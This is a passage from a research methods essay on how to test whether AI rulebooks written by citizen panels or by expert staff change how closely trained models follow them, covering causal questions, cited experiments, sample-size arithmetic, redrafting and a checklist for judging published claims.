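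The effect may therefore depend partly on what people expect from each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that the group chose the fine also learns that others wanted it and might expect them to cooperate. Dal Bó and his co-authors concluded that this information did not explain their 2010 result, but a shared decision could still help people coordinate in other ways. A chatbot deciding whether to give medical advice has no partner to coordinate with. It also never voted on its rules, and the immediate effect in the experiment appeared only among people who had voted for the fine.

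A model that reads about a public process is more like a citizen who hears about one. Hirschl and Hudson, in *A Fair Process Matters*, studied such people in two experiments covering six countries. In one experiment, people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States read a constitution of nearly 8,000 words, based on Iceland's 2011 draft. Three weeks later, they all read the same revised version. One group also read that tens of thousands of people had sent in comments, which staff had analysed and the drafters had considered carefully. This group was not told that the comments had changed the text.

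People who read this description rated their support about half a point higher on a ten-point scale. They also agreed more strongly that the constitution "must be upheld and respected in all circumstances", which is closer to adherence than general support is. People who had commented on the draft but did not read the description were no more supportive than the control group.

These results are less secure than they look. The main analysis covered only 467 people, because Hirschl and Hudson left out those who spent less than ten minutes on the second survey. The fairness group had more to read, so this cut-off may have kept a different mix in each group. When they analysed each country separately and included the faster readers, the description had no significant effect at the 5% level in any country. The estimates for the United States and Australia were slightly negative.

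Their other experiment, in Australia, Britain, Ireland and Switzerland, used five short articles on subjects such as free expression and term limits. The control group and the group that read about a fair process each saw randomly chosen revisions, so the texts came from the same range in both groups, much as in an interventional direct effect. Reading about the fair process did not significantly change support. Even people who saw every article change in the direction they had voted for were no more supportive than the control group.

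Both designs address a definite question, though the evidence for a benefit is weak. They also measure what people say about a constitution, and someone can support one without obeying it.

### Whether the question has a definite meaning

These experiments show that the effect of process, with content held fixed, has a definite meaning at least sometimes. Critics of matched-content swaps may be making a narrower objection, and some of those objections are sound.

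The simplest objection is that swapping the process while holding the text fixed answers a different question from the policymaker's. This is true while the choice between processes is still open, but not once the rulebook is final. Even when the objection holds, the question can have a clear answer, though it may not be useful for a particular decision.

### Texts that only one process would write

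A more serious complaint is that the processes may have no texts in common. Overlap means that each process could in practice have produced the text in question, m. In the earlier notation, where A = 1 is the public process and A = 0 is expert drafting:

P(M = m | A = 1) > 0 and P(M = m | A = 0) > 0

Some groups in the experiment by Dal Bó and his co-authors met a similar condition. When a group's vote was tied at two each, the computer broke the tie, so the group could end up with or without the fine, through either its own vote or the computer's decision. A group that voted unanimously for the fine could never have rejected it democratically. The tied groups allow a clean comparison, but they were few, so using only them meant losing most of the data.

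Two groups will hardly ever write the same thirty-word AI rule, so a researcher who requires identical wording will find overlap only among very short rules. Overlap is much more common if rules only have to match on topic, precision and exceptions. But their wording can then differ in ways that the coding does not capture, and those differences might affect adherence.

Some features may appear in only one list. Anthropic's 2023 list, for example, included rules with exceptions, which the public's list lacked. Statistical adjustment of those two lists therefore cannot show how public authorship would affect adherence to rules with exceptions. An analyst would have to assume that the effect is the same as for rules without them.

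The complaint still applies to any text that one of the processes would never produce. For instance, a vote on single sentences is very unlikely to produce an 84-page constitution that explains its reasons, so asking how well a model would follow that constitution if such a vote had written it means asking about a case that does not happen. The question can be answered if the public process changes enough to produce such a text, for example by giving a panel several months and a drafting team, but the answer would then be about the new process rather than the vote.

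Relabelling avoids part of this problem because a researcher can put any name on any text, but the label has to be believable. In Germani and Spitale's study, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement arguing that Taiwan is an independent country. The score was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The reason given in its output was that someone from China should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. The model was reacting to an apparent mismatch between the author and the content. A model might react similarly if told that a public vote had produced 84 pages of philosophy, and its reaction would not show how it treats rules that the public really wrote.

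### Rewriting as a third process

If the texts do not overlap, a researcher can rewrite them until they do. The objection is that a rewritten public rulebook comes from a public process followed by editing, and the editing can affect adherence too.

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman pointed out in *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008) that people can lose weight in many ways, including diet, exercise and surgery, and that these may affect lifespan differently. "The effect of obesity" is therefore unclear until researchers specify how weight is changed. In *Does water kill?* (2016), Hernán argues that researchers should keep specifying an intervention more precisely until the remaining vagueness no longer matters for the result.

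The instruction "make the public's rules as precise as the experts'" is vague in the same way. A lawyer or a language model could do the editing alone, or an editor could take each open question back to the participants. For the rule about concern for a user's health, a cautious lawyer might require every answer to recommend a doctor, while the participants might want this only in emergencies. Both versions would be precise, but they would train different behaviour.

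Hernán's remedy works here. A researcher can name the editor, describe the editor's instructions, and say whether the participants approved the result. The effect of this combined process then has a clear meaning, and a developer planning to hire a drafting office would want to know it. But the researcher cannot report it as the effect of public authorship alone. Having the same editor revise both the public and expert texts makes the comparison fairer, but the editor may change a vague public text much more than a precise expert one.

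How much of this complaint still holds therefore depends on the amount of editing. Correcting spelling in a hundred rules is unlikely to matter. If the editor had to settle dozens of cases that the public had left open, much of the final content is the editor's, and the label "written by the public" is only partly true.

### When the content is part of participation

One objection is that fixing the content removes part of what participation is. This objection comes closest to showing that a swap is meaningless. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a related argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019).

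Researchers who study discrimination often send employers matching job applications under names that suggest different races. They usually treat the gap in replies as the effect of race with everything else equal. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this misunderstands race, because race is a category made up of social meanings and relations. On this view, a person's race can't be changed while the rest of their social position stays the same, and a researcher who removes those meanings and relations to isolate race is no longer studying race.

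The argument, applied to AI rules, is that participation consists of the public deciding what the rules say. If the organisers guarantee in advance that the final text will match the staff's draft, the public has no influence and is not really participating. An experiment on such a process could not show what real participation does.

The analogy with race is limited because someone organises a participatory process, with separate steps and a list of who did what, whereas nobody organises a person's race. Participation also doesn't depend on any particular wording. Two fully participatory assemblies could adopt opposite rules about whether a chatbot should share political opinions. The public must have been able to change the text, but the final version can still match the experts'.

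In the voting experiment, when the computer counted a group's votes, the players controlled the rule, and some groups chose the same fine that the computer imposed on others. The rules in those groups had the same content even though nobody had fixed it in advance. A developer could do something similar by promising to adopt whatever a panel wrote and then looking at cases where the panel and the staff had independently written the same rule.

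The objection therefore holds when organisers decide the text beforehand, but not when two free processes happen to produce the same text. For the same reason, labelling a staff document "written by citizens" can show how a model responds to those words, but not what happens when citizens have power over its rules. Rewriting falls in between, because participants lose some control each time an editor changes the text without their approval.

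### Labels that change how a model reads a rule

Two models given identical words may still not get the same content, because a label can change what the words seem to mean. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey describe this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). Suppose one version of a survey calls a foreign country a democracy and another version doesn't. People who read "democracy" may also picture a richer or more European country. If they are then less willing to support an attack on it, the reason could be one of these other beliefs rather than democracy itself.

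A model might interpret "avoid harmful advice" in an everyday sense if it attributes the rule to the public, and in a legal sense if it attributes the rule to lawyers. Its behaviour would then change because it was applying a different requirement, even if it gave both groups the same authority.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to name the authors wants to know the full effect of naming them, including any change in how the model reads the rules. A researcher who wants to know whether models respect the public's authority has to separate that change from any change in how closely the model follows the rules. The researcher could ask the model under each label which of 200 borderline answers the rule allows. If it accepts 120 under the public label and 90 under the staff label, the label has changed how it reads the rule. Adding worked examples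 that settle those cases should narrow the gap, and the researcher could then test whether adherence still differs.

Dafoe and his co-authors also suggest describing the feature of interest as the result of chance, so that it reveals less about everything else. For AI rules, the prompt could say that a citizens' panel and the company's staff each wrote the same rule, and a coin toss decided whose version the company adopted. A model would then have less reason to infer anything about the content from the name of the group. This only works for rules that both groups could plausibly have written, so it also depends on overlap.

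### Splitting the process into parts

Defenders of the swap can reply to most of these complaints by varying one part of the process at a time, as in the example of a cigarette without nicotine, instead of treating "process" as a single thing. They can then ask what effect the name has, which is a clear question even if the effect of participation apart from its content has no clear meaning.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 181 people. Participants voted on three proposals about work, such as raising the American minimum wage to $30 an hour, and every decision went against them. Some had first discussed the topics with an AI interviewer. Some could explore a display that showed where other participants stood and played recordings of their experiences. The researchers varied the interview and the display independently,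 which gave four groups.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. Their stated willingness to abide by the decision also rose by 0.34 standard deviations, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). The researchers could attribute these changes to the display because it was the only part of the process that differed.

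However, the effects of the parts were not additive. Among people who had been through the interview, the display increased trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that these people may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. Hirschl and Hudson's estimates follow the same pattern but are too imprecise to show a real difference. Describing a fair process increased support by 0.25 on their main scale among people who had not commented on the draft, and by about 0.11 among those who had.

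Splitting the process into parts therefore answers the complaint about meaning, but it does not produce a single pure process effect. If the effect of one part depends on the others, a researcher has to report it with the conditions under which it holds. An example is the effect of naming the public when the public also controlled the text.

An organiser who gives a panel full control over the wording cannot guarantee what it will be. A researcher can therefore vary the panel's control and let the text change as a result, or fix the text and vary the label, but cannot do both for the same rule.

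## Designing a study that answers the policy question

To estimate the total effect of choosing one process over the other, researchers would run each process many times, let the texts differ, and compare the models trained on those texts.

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) used the same design to study village politics in Indonesia. Each of 49 villages was to propose two infrastructure projects for funding, one for the whole village and one for its women. Olken randomly assigned villages to choose their projects either at meetings attended mainly by officials and representatives or by a vote open to all adults (all women, for the women's project). He did not require the villages to pick the same projects.

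Voting did not change the type of project that villages as a whole proposed, such as a road or an irrigation system, but it moved the women's projects to poorer areas. Villagers were also much more satisfied where there was a vote, and said they were more willing to contribute labour or materials. If Olken had fixed the projects in advance, he would have missed the change in the women's projects. However, all the villages drew up their lists of possible projects in the same way, so the experiment tested only the final choice. A study in which citizens and staff voted on the same draft rules would also test only the final choice, and would probably underestimate how much the two groups' texts differ.

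### Running the two processes

Before anyone writes a rule, the researchers should describe each process as the developer would run it. For the public process, they should describe how organisers recruit people, what participants read and hear, how their votes or drafts become one text, and who edits it. For expert drafting, they should describe which staff take part, how long they have and who approves the result. Huang and colleagues' flowchart of such decisions is a good starting point. Dadomo describes how the French climate convention had a committee to run the work programme and another to guarantee impartiality, as well as its legal specialists. If a developer would pay for similar support, the study should include it.

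If organisers change the briefing partway through a study, later panels go through a different process. Degeling, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Community perspectives on the benefits and risks*, convened four juries in Australia to consider whether health authorities should link the genomes of disease-causing microbes to personal data, including social media data, to detect outbreaks. After feedback from the second jury, the researchers added a presentation on privacy risks. All 9 members of the first jury supported the system, followed by 10 of 14, 8 of 14 and 4 of 11 in the later juries. The juries met in different places, so the new presentation may not explain the decline. Organisers who expect to revise their briefing should do so during pilot panels and leave those panels out of the results.

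The researchers then assign the work at random. They could list 32 topics, pair those that seem equally hard for a model, and toss a coin to decide which topic in each pair goes to a citizens' panel, with the other going to staff. A different panel or staff team should write the rules for each topic. If one panel covered all 16 topics assigned to citizens, a single careful member could improve all 16 sets of rules, and nobody could distinguish that person's influence from the effect of public participation.

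A developer that needs one rulebook for a general-purpose chatbot might instead ask every panel and every team to write a complete rulebook on the same topics. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be lawyers or ordinary citizens, so they should instead draw panel members at random from the public and randomise the dates and the order of the training runs. They should draw the teams from people the developer would actually use. No group should see another group's draft.

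After that, the researchers should not edit the rulebooks, either to match their lengths, as Huang and colleagues did, or to remove contradictions that the real process would have left in.

### Training, scoring and reading the texts

The study should apply every rulebook to the same starting model, with the same data and settings, because differences between models can be larger than any plausible effect of a rulebook. According to *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o violated 41.5% of the Model Spec's hard constraints under pressure and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%, while two models unconnected to the Spec's authors violated 22.0% and 23.2%.

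The researchers should repeat the whole comparison on at least one other model. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models different sets of medical ethics principles. On a set of difficult dilemmas, the WHO principles worked best for eight of the ten, but they lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25. Researchers who tested only Llama-3-8B would have drawn the wrong conclusion about most of the other models.

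All the models then take the same behavioural test, and the graders should not know which process produced which model. The test also needs questions that a model is likely to get wrong without the rulebook. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a strong model answered 94.2% of questions about a constitution correctly without seeing it and 98.3% when given the text. Seeing the entire constitution raised the score by only 4 points, so that test could hardly reveal a 5-point difference between two rulebooks. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the questions to a model with no rulebook and dropping most of those it gets right.

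The researchers should estimate the total effect first, then examine the texts to explain it. Coders who don't know where each rulebook came from can score it for vagueness, aspiration and contradiction, and the researchers can check whether the vaguer rulebooks produced worse models. A correlation would be weak evidence that vagueness was the cause, because vaguer rulebooks may differ in other ways. With 16 rulebooks from a process, it would also have to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Redrafting the same rulebooks gives stronger evidence.

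### Why the number of rulebooks sets the sample size

Two panels can reach different conclusions even when organisers treat them identically. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries of 18 people that had the same programme, materials and facilitators. The juries voted similarly on three uses of AI, but on recruitment one jury split evenly between three systems, while 14 members of the other chose the same system. The third and fourth Australian juries also saw the same presentations and reached opposite verdicts, though with so few jurors that difference could easily be due to chance.

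Rulebooks from the same process will therefore vary, and researchers have to show that the gap between processes is larger than this variation would produce. The number of rulebooks they need from each process is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

SD is the standard deviation of adherence scores among rulebooks from one process. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a gap of the stated size if it exists. If SD is 5 points:

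For a 5-point gap, n = 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 25 = 15.7, or 16 rulebooks per process

For a 3-point gap, n = 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 9 = 43.6, or 44 rulebooks per process

A more exact calculation for small samples adds one rulebook per process in each case.

The formula assumes researchers know each rulebook's score exactly. In practice they estimate it from a limited number of test prompts, and more prompts make the estimate more precise. The table assumes models pass about 80% of prompts. Its last column is for studies that have one rulebook per process and treat prompts as the sample. It shows how often such a study would report a significant difference if the processes were equally good on average.

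| Prompts per rulebook | Rulebooks needed per process for a 5-point gap | False "significant" results with one rulebook per process |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 88% |

Adding prompts can't reduce the number of rulebooks needed below 16. It also makes comparing just one rulebook from each process more misleading. With 10,000 prompts, almost any difference between two rulebooks is statistically significant, and two rulebooks from the same process would usually differ too.

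Psychologists face the same problem when many people respond to a few pictures or words. *Power contours* (2019), written for experimental psychology and neuroscience, notes that the number of stimuli limits a study's power even with infinitely many participants.

If researchers ignore the variation between stimuli, adding participants can push the false positive rate towards 100%, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019). In a study of AI rules, the rulebooks correspond to the stimuli, and the test prompts correspond to the participants.

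Medical statisticians reject the one-against-one design. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) criticised a Thai trial that gave a treatment for depression at one hospital and compared its 41 patients with 41 at another. With one hospital in each group, the trial had 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 degrees of freedom, so its data couldn't show how much hospitals differ regardless of treatment. The critics concluded that the trial's results were associations and not evidence that the treatment worked. The comparison by Huang and colleagues has the same structure. It can show that two particular texts produced different models, but it can't identify an effect of the process, however many prompts researchers run.

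Even a small amount of variation between groups can make a study impossible. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, discuss a plan to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50% with help from support workers. A trial that randomised individual women would need 385 in each arm. A trial that randomised midwifery teams would need more than 385 × ρ teams in each arm, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between teams. If ρ were 0.005, two teams would be enough. If it were 0.07, the trial would need 27, and only 20 were available, so it could not have reached the planned power however many women it recruited. In the rulebook example, ρ is only about 0.015, yet the study needs 16 rulebooks per process.

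The 5-point standard deviation is an assumption. If the true figure were 8, detecting a 5-point gap would take 41 rulebooks per process. A pilot with five rulebooks from each process would help, but the true standard deviation could still be almost twice the pilot's estimate. Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, recommend using many groups partly because this protects a study against wrong assumptions like this. In one of their examples, doubling ρ from 0.005 to 0.01 cut the power from 80% to 70.8% with five groups per condition, but only to 77.7% with 20.

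Researchers with a limited budget should usually add more rulebooks before repeating the training on each one. If chance differences between training runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study with one run per rulebook needs 18 rulebooks per process instead of 16. Five runs per rulebook would bring the number back to 16, but would take 160 training runs in total instead of 36.

### Cheaper versions and what they lose

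Panels are expensive. Each member of the British juries received £500 for five days plus £25 for expenses, or £9,450 per jury. At that rate, paying participants would cost about £151,000 for 16 panels and £416,000 for 44, and facilitators, experts and venues would cost extra.

Smaller panels may save less money than they seem to. If all the variation between rulebooks came from which people happened to be on each panel, cutting panels from 18 members to six would triple the variance. The study would then need 48 panels instead of 16, for the same total of 288 people. Smaller panels save money only if much of the variation comes from something else, such as the facilitators. Six people may also discuss and compromise differently from 18, so the result might not apply to the process the developer plans to run.

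Prompting takes much less time and compute than training, because researchers can put each rulebook in a model's instructions and test it immediately. But a prompted model sees the whole rulebook when it answers, so it can consult an exception or weigh two conflicting rules, whereas Constitutional AI applies one principle at a time. Prompting could therefore hide the damage that contradictions do in training, or exaggerate the disadvantage of a very long rulebook. A reasonable compromise is to prompt with all 32 rulebooks, train on eight of them, and check whether those eight rank in a similar order under both methods.

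Using simulated participants is the cheapest design but also the weakest. Anthis and colleagues found that simulated people readily accepted almost any policy, and that agents had more influence on a group's decision when they wrote longer messages or were less cooperative. The underlying language model also mattered. Researchers could therefore change the rules a simulated panel produces by changing its instructions, even if what the public wants stayed the same.

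Real people also change their minds during a discussion. In the same study, participants who joined a discussion changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Simulated panels can help researchers rehearse the procedure and find faults in the test, but they can't establish the effect of public participation.

### Separating poor drafting from different wishes

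Suppose a study finds that models trained on public rules score 9 points lower than models trained on expert rules. The developer still needs to know whether better drafting would close the gap. To find out, researchers can train one model on each rulebook as its writers left it and another on a professionally edited copy. The editor follows the same instructions for every text and isn't told who wrote it. These instructions are to clarify wording and resolve conflicts without changing what the rules are meant to achieve.

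The table shows two invented sets of results.

| | Public, as written | Public, redrafted | Expert, as written | Expert, redrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting defect | 74% | 84% | 83% | 85% |
| Different wishes | 74% | 76% | 83% | 85% |

In the first row, redrafting adds 10 points to the public rules and 2 to the expert rules, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1. In that case, the developer could keep the public process and hire an editor. In the second row, redrafting adds 2 points to both, and the gap stays at 9 points.

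A gap that survives redrafting doesn't prove that the public wants something different, because the editor may simply have done a poor job. The researchers should look at where the models lose points. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and experts and citizens disagree about the right answer to 20 of them. The models trained on redrafted rules score as follows:

Public rules = 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 86 = 76%

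Expert rules = 0.2 × 81 + 0.8 × 86 = 85%

Both models pass 86% of the 80 uncontested questions, so the whole gap comes from the other 20. If panel members see the answers to those 20 and prefer the ones the test marks as wrong, the model is doing what they wanted, and more editing would be a mistake. But if the gap were spread evenly across all 100 questions, a difference in what people want would be a poor explanation.

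Redrafting every rulebook reduces the number of rulebooks and trained models the study needs. If the improvement from redrafting varies between rulebooks with a standard deviation of 5 points, 16 rulebooks per process are enough to detect a 5-point difference in average improvement between the two processes. The study would then need 32 rulebooks and 64 trained models. Using separate rulebooks for each of the four groups would require 32 per group, or 128 in total. The researchers should also use several editors and give each one some public and some expert texts, because they can't tell from one editor's work what editors generally achieve.

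Language models can do part of the editing. At Cisco, Berlin and Swanda have a person identify a problem and give a direction, such as to exclude professional criticism from the definition of harassment. An AI system then revises the text and checks it for conflicts, and the person accepts or rejects the result. Giving such a direction means deciding what the rule should cover, so in a public process the panel would have to make or at least approve those decisions.

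### Whether the public still wrote the rules

To judge whether an edited rulebook still belongs to the public, it is more useful to count changed decisions than changed words. An editor can reverse a rule by deleting "not", or rewrite a whole paragraph without changing any decision that follows from it.

Suppose independent readers apply a panel's original rules to 200 borderline requests and find that the text settles 120 and leaves 80 open. The edited version settles 190, including 70 of the open ones. Before seeing the edits, the panel members say how they would decide each request. Their decisions match the edited version on 60 of those 70 and differ on 10. The editor has also reversed 4 of the original 120 decisions. The researchers should send the 10 mismatches and the 4 reversals back to the panel.

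A sensible standard is that the public wrote a rule if the panel made or knowingly approved its important decisions. This standard sets no cutoff for the number of changes, because one unapproved reversal on whether a chatbot may report a user to the police could matter more than a hundred grammar corrections. The claim "written by the public" should cover only the rules that meet the standard, even if the developer adopts the whole document.

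The researchers should show participants the original and edited versions of each rule and ask whether the meaning has changed. Asking whether they are satisfied is less useful, because people can be pleased with a process for reasons other than its result. In Olken's experiment, voting made villagers more satisfied even with the general projects, whose types had not changed. Some participants will also approve whatever organisers show them. To detect this, researchers can include, without telling participants, a few false edits that remove an exception or reverse a priority. If 90% approve the real edits and 85% approve the false ones, their approval is weak evidence that the real edits preserved the meaning.

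Official counts of adopted proposals can't replace this check. Modern Ghana reported that the French government said it had carried out 75 of the climate convention's proposals and was working on another 71. Yet according to Carbone 4, the convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its implementation. That score rates the government's actions, so it isn't evidence that the lawyers misrepresented the members' ideas. Only 119 of the 150 original members registered for the final vote, and the rest may have had different views. A study of AI rules should therefore report how many participants responded as well as what they said.

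A panel's approval also doesn't show that the wider public agrees. Giraudet and Fourniau (2022) found that members of the French convention reached consensus but did not win significant support from the broader public. A developer that wants to claim general support would have to ask a new sample of people.

Finally, an approval round is part of the process being studied, because it takes time and participants who know they can reject an edit may write differently. If a study includes one but the developer would skip it in practice, the result will not apply to the developer's process.

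### A checklist for judging published claims

The same points apply to claims about existing research. Caputo writes that the "equivalent, or even superior" performance of the public model trained by Huang and colleagues points towards a more democratic kind of alignment. The experiment shows that training on public input is feasible, but it used only one rulebook from each process and didn't measure how closely the models followed them, so it can't show how well public rules work in general.

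A significant result from a small study also needs caution. *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements* (2015) explains that low-powered studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect and sometimes get the direction wrong. Suppose the real gap is 3 points, the standard deviation is 5, and a study has four rulebooks per process. The result can be significant only if the observed gap is about 7 points or more, over twice the real one.

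| Question to ask | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Does the study estimate the effect it draws conclusions about? | It gives both models the same text, then recommends which process to fund. |
| How many rulebooks came from each process? | There is one of each, or the analysis treats thousands of prompts as the sample. |
| Could a significant gap be exaggerated? | The study has only a few rulebooks and reports a surprisingly large effect. |
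| Does "no difference" mean that the processes are equally good? | The margin of error includes gaps large enough to matter. |
| How did topics or panels reach each process? | The public received the controversial topics and staff received the technical ones. |
| Did the researchers run realistic processes? | They matched the texts' lengths, or gave only one side a professional editor. |
| Were the models otherwise identical? | The models came from different companies or had different training data. |
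| Did every model face the same standard? | The researchers scored each model only on its own rulebook. |
| Could the rulebook affect the score? | A model with no rulebook already passes nearly every question. |
| Does the outcome measure adherence? | The study reports only harmlessness, helpfulness or satisfaction. |
| Is there evidence for the explanation? | The researchers blame vague wording after picking a few bad rules from one list. |
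| Did the public approve the final wording? | Participants never saw the edited text, or approved false edits as readily as real ones. |
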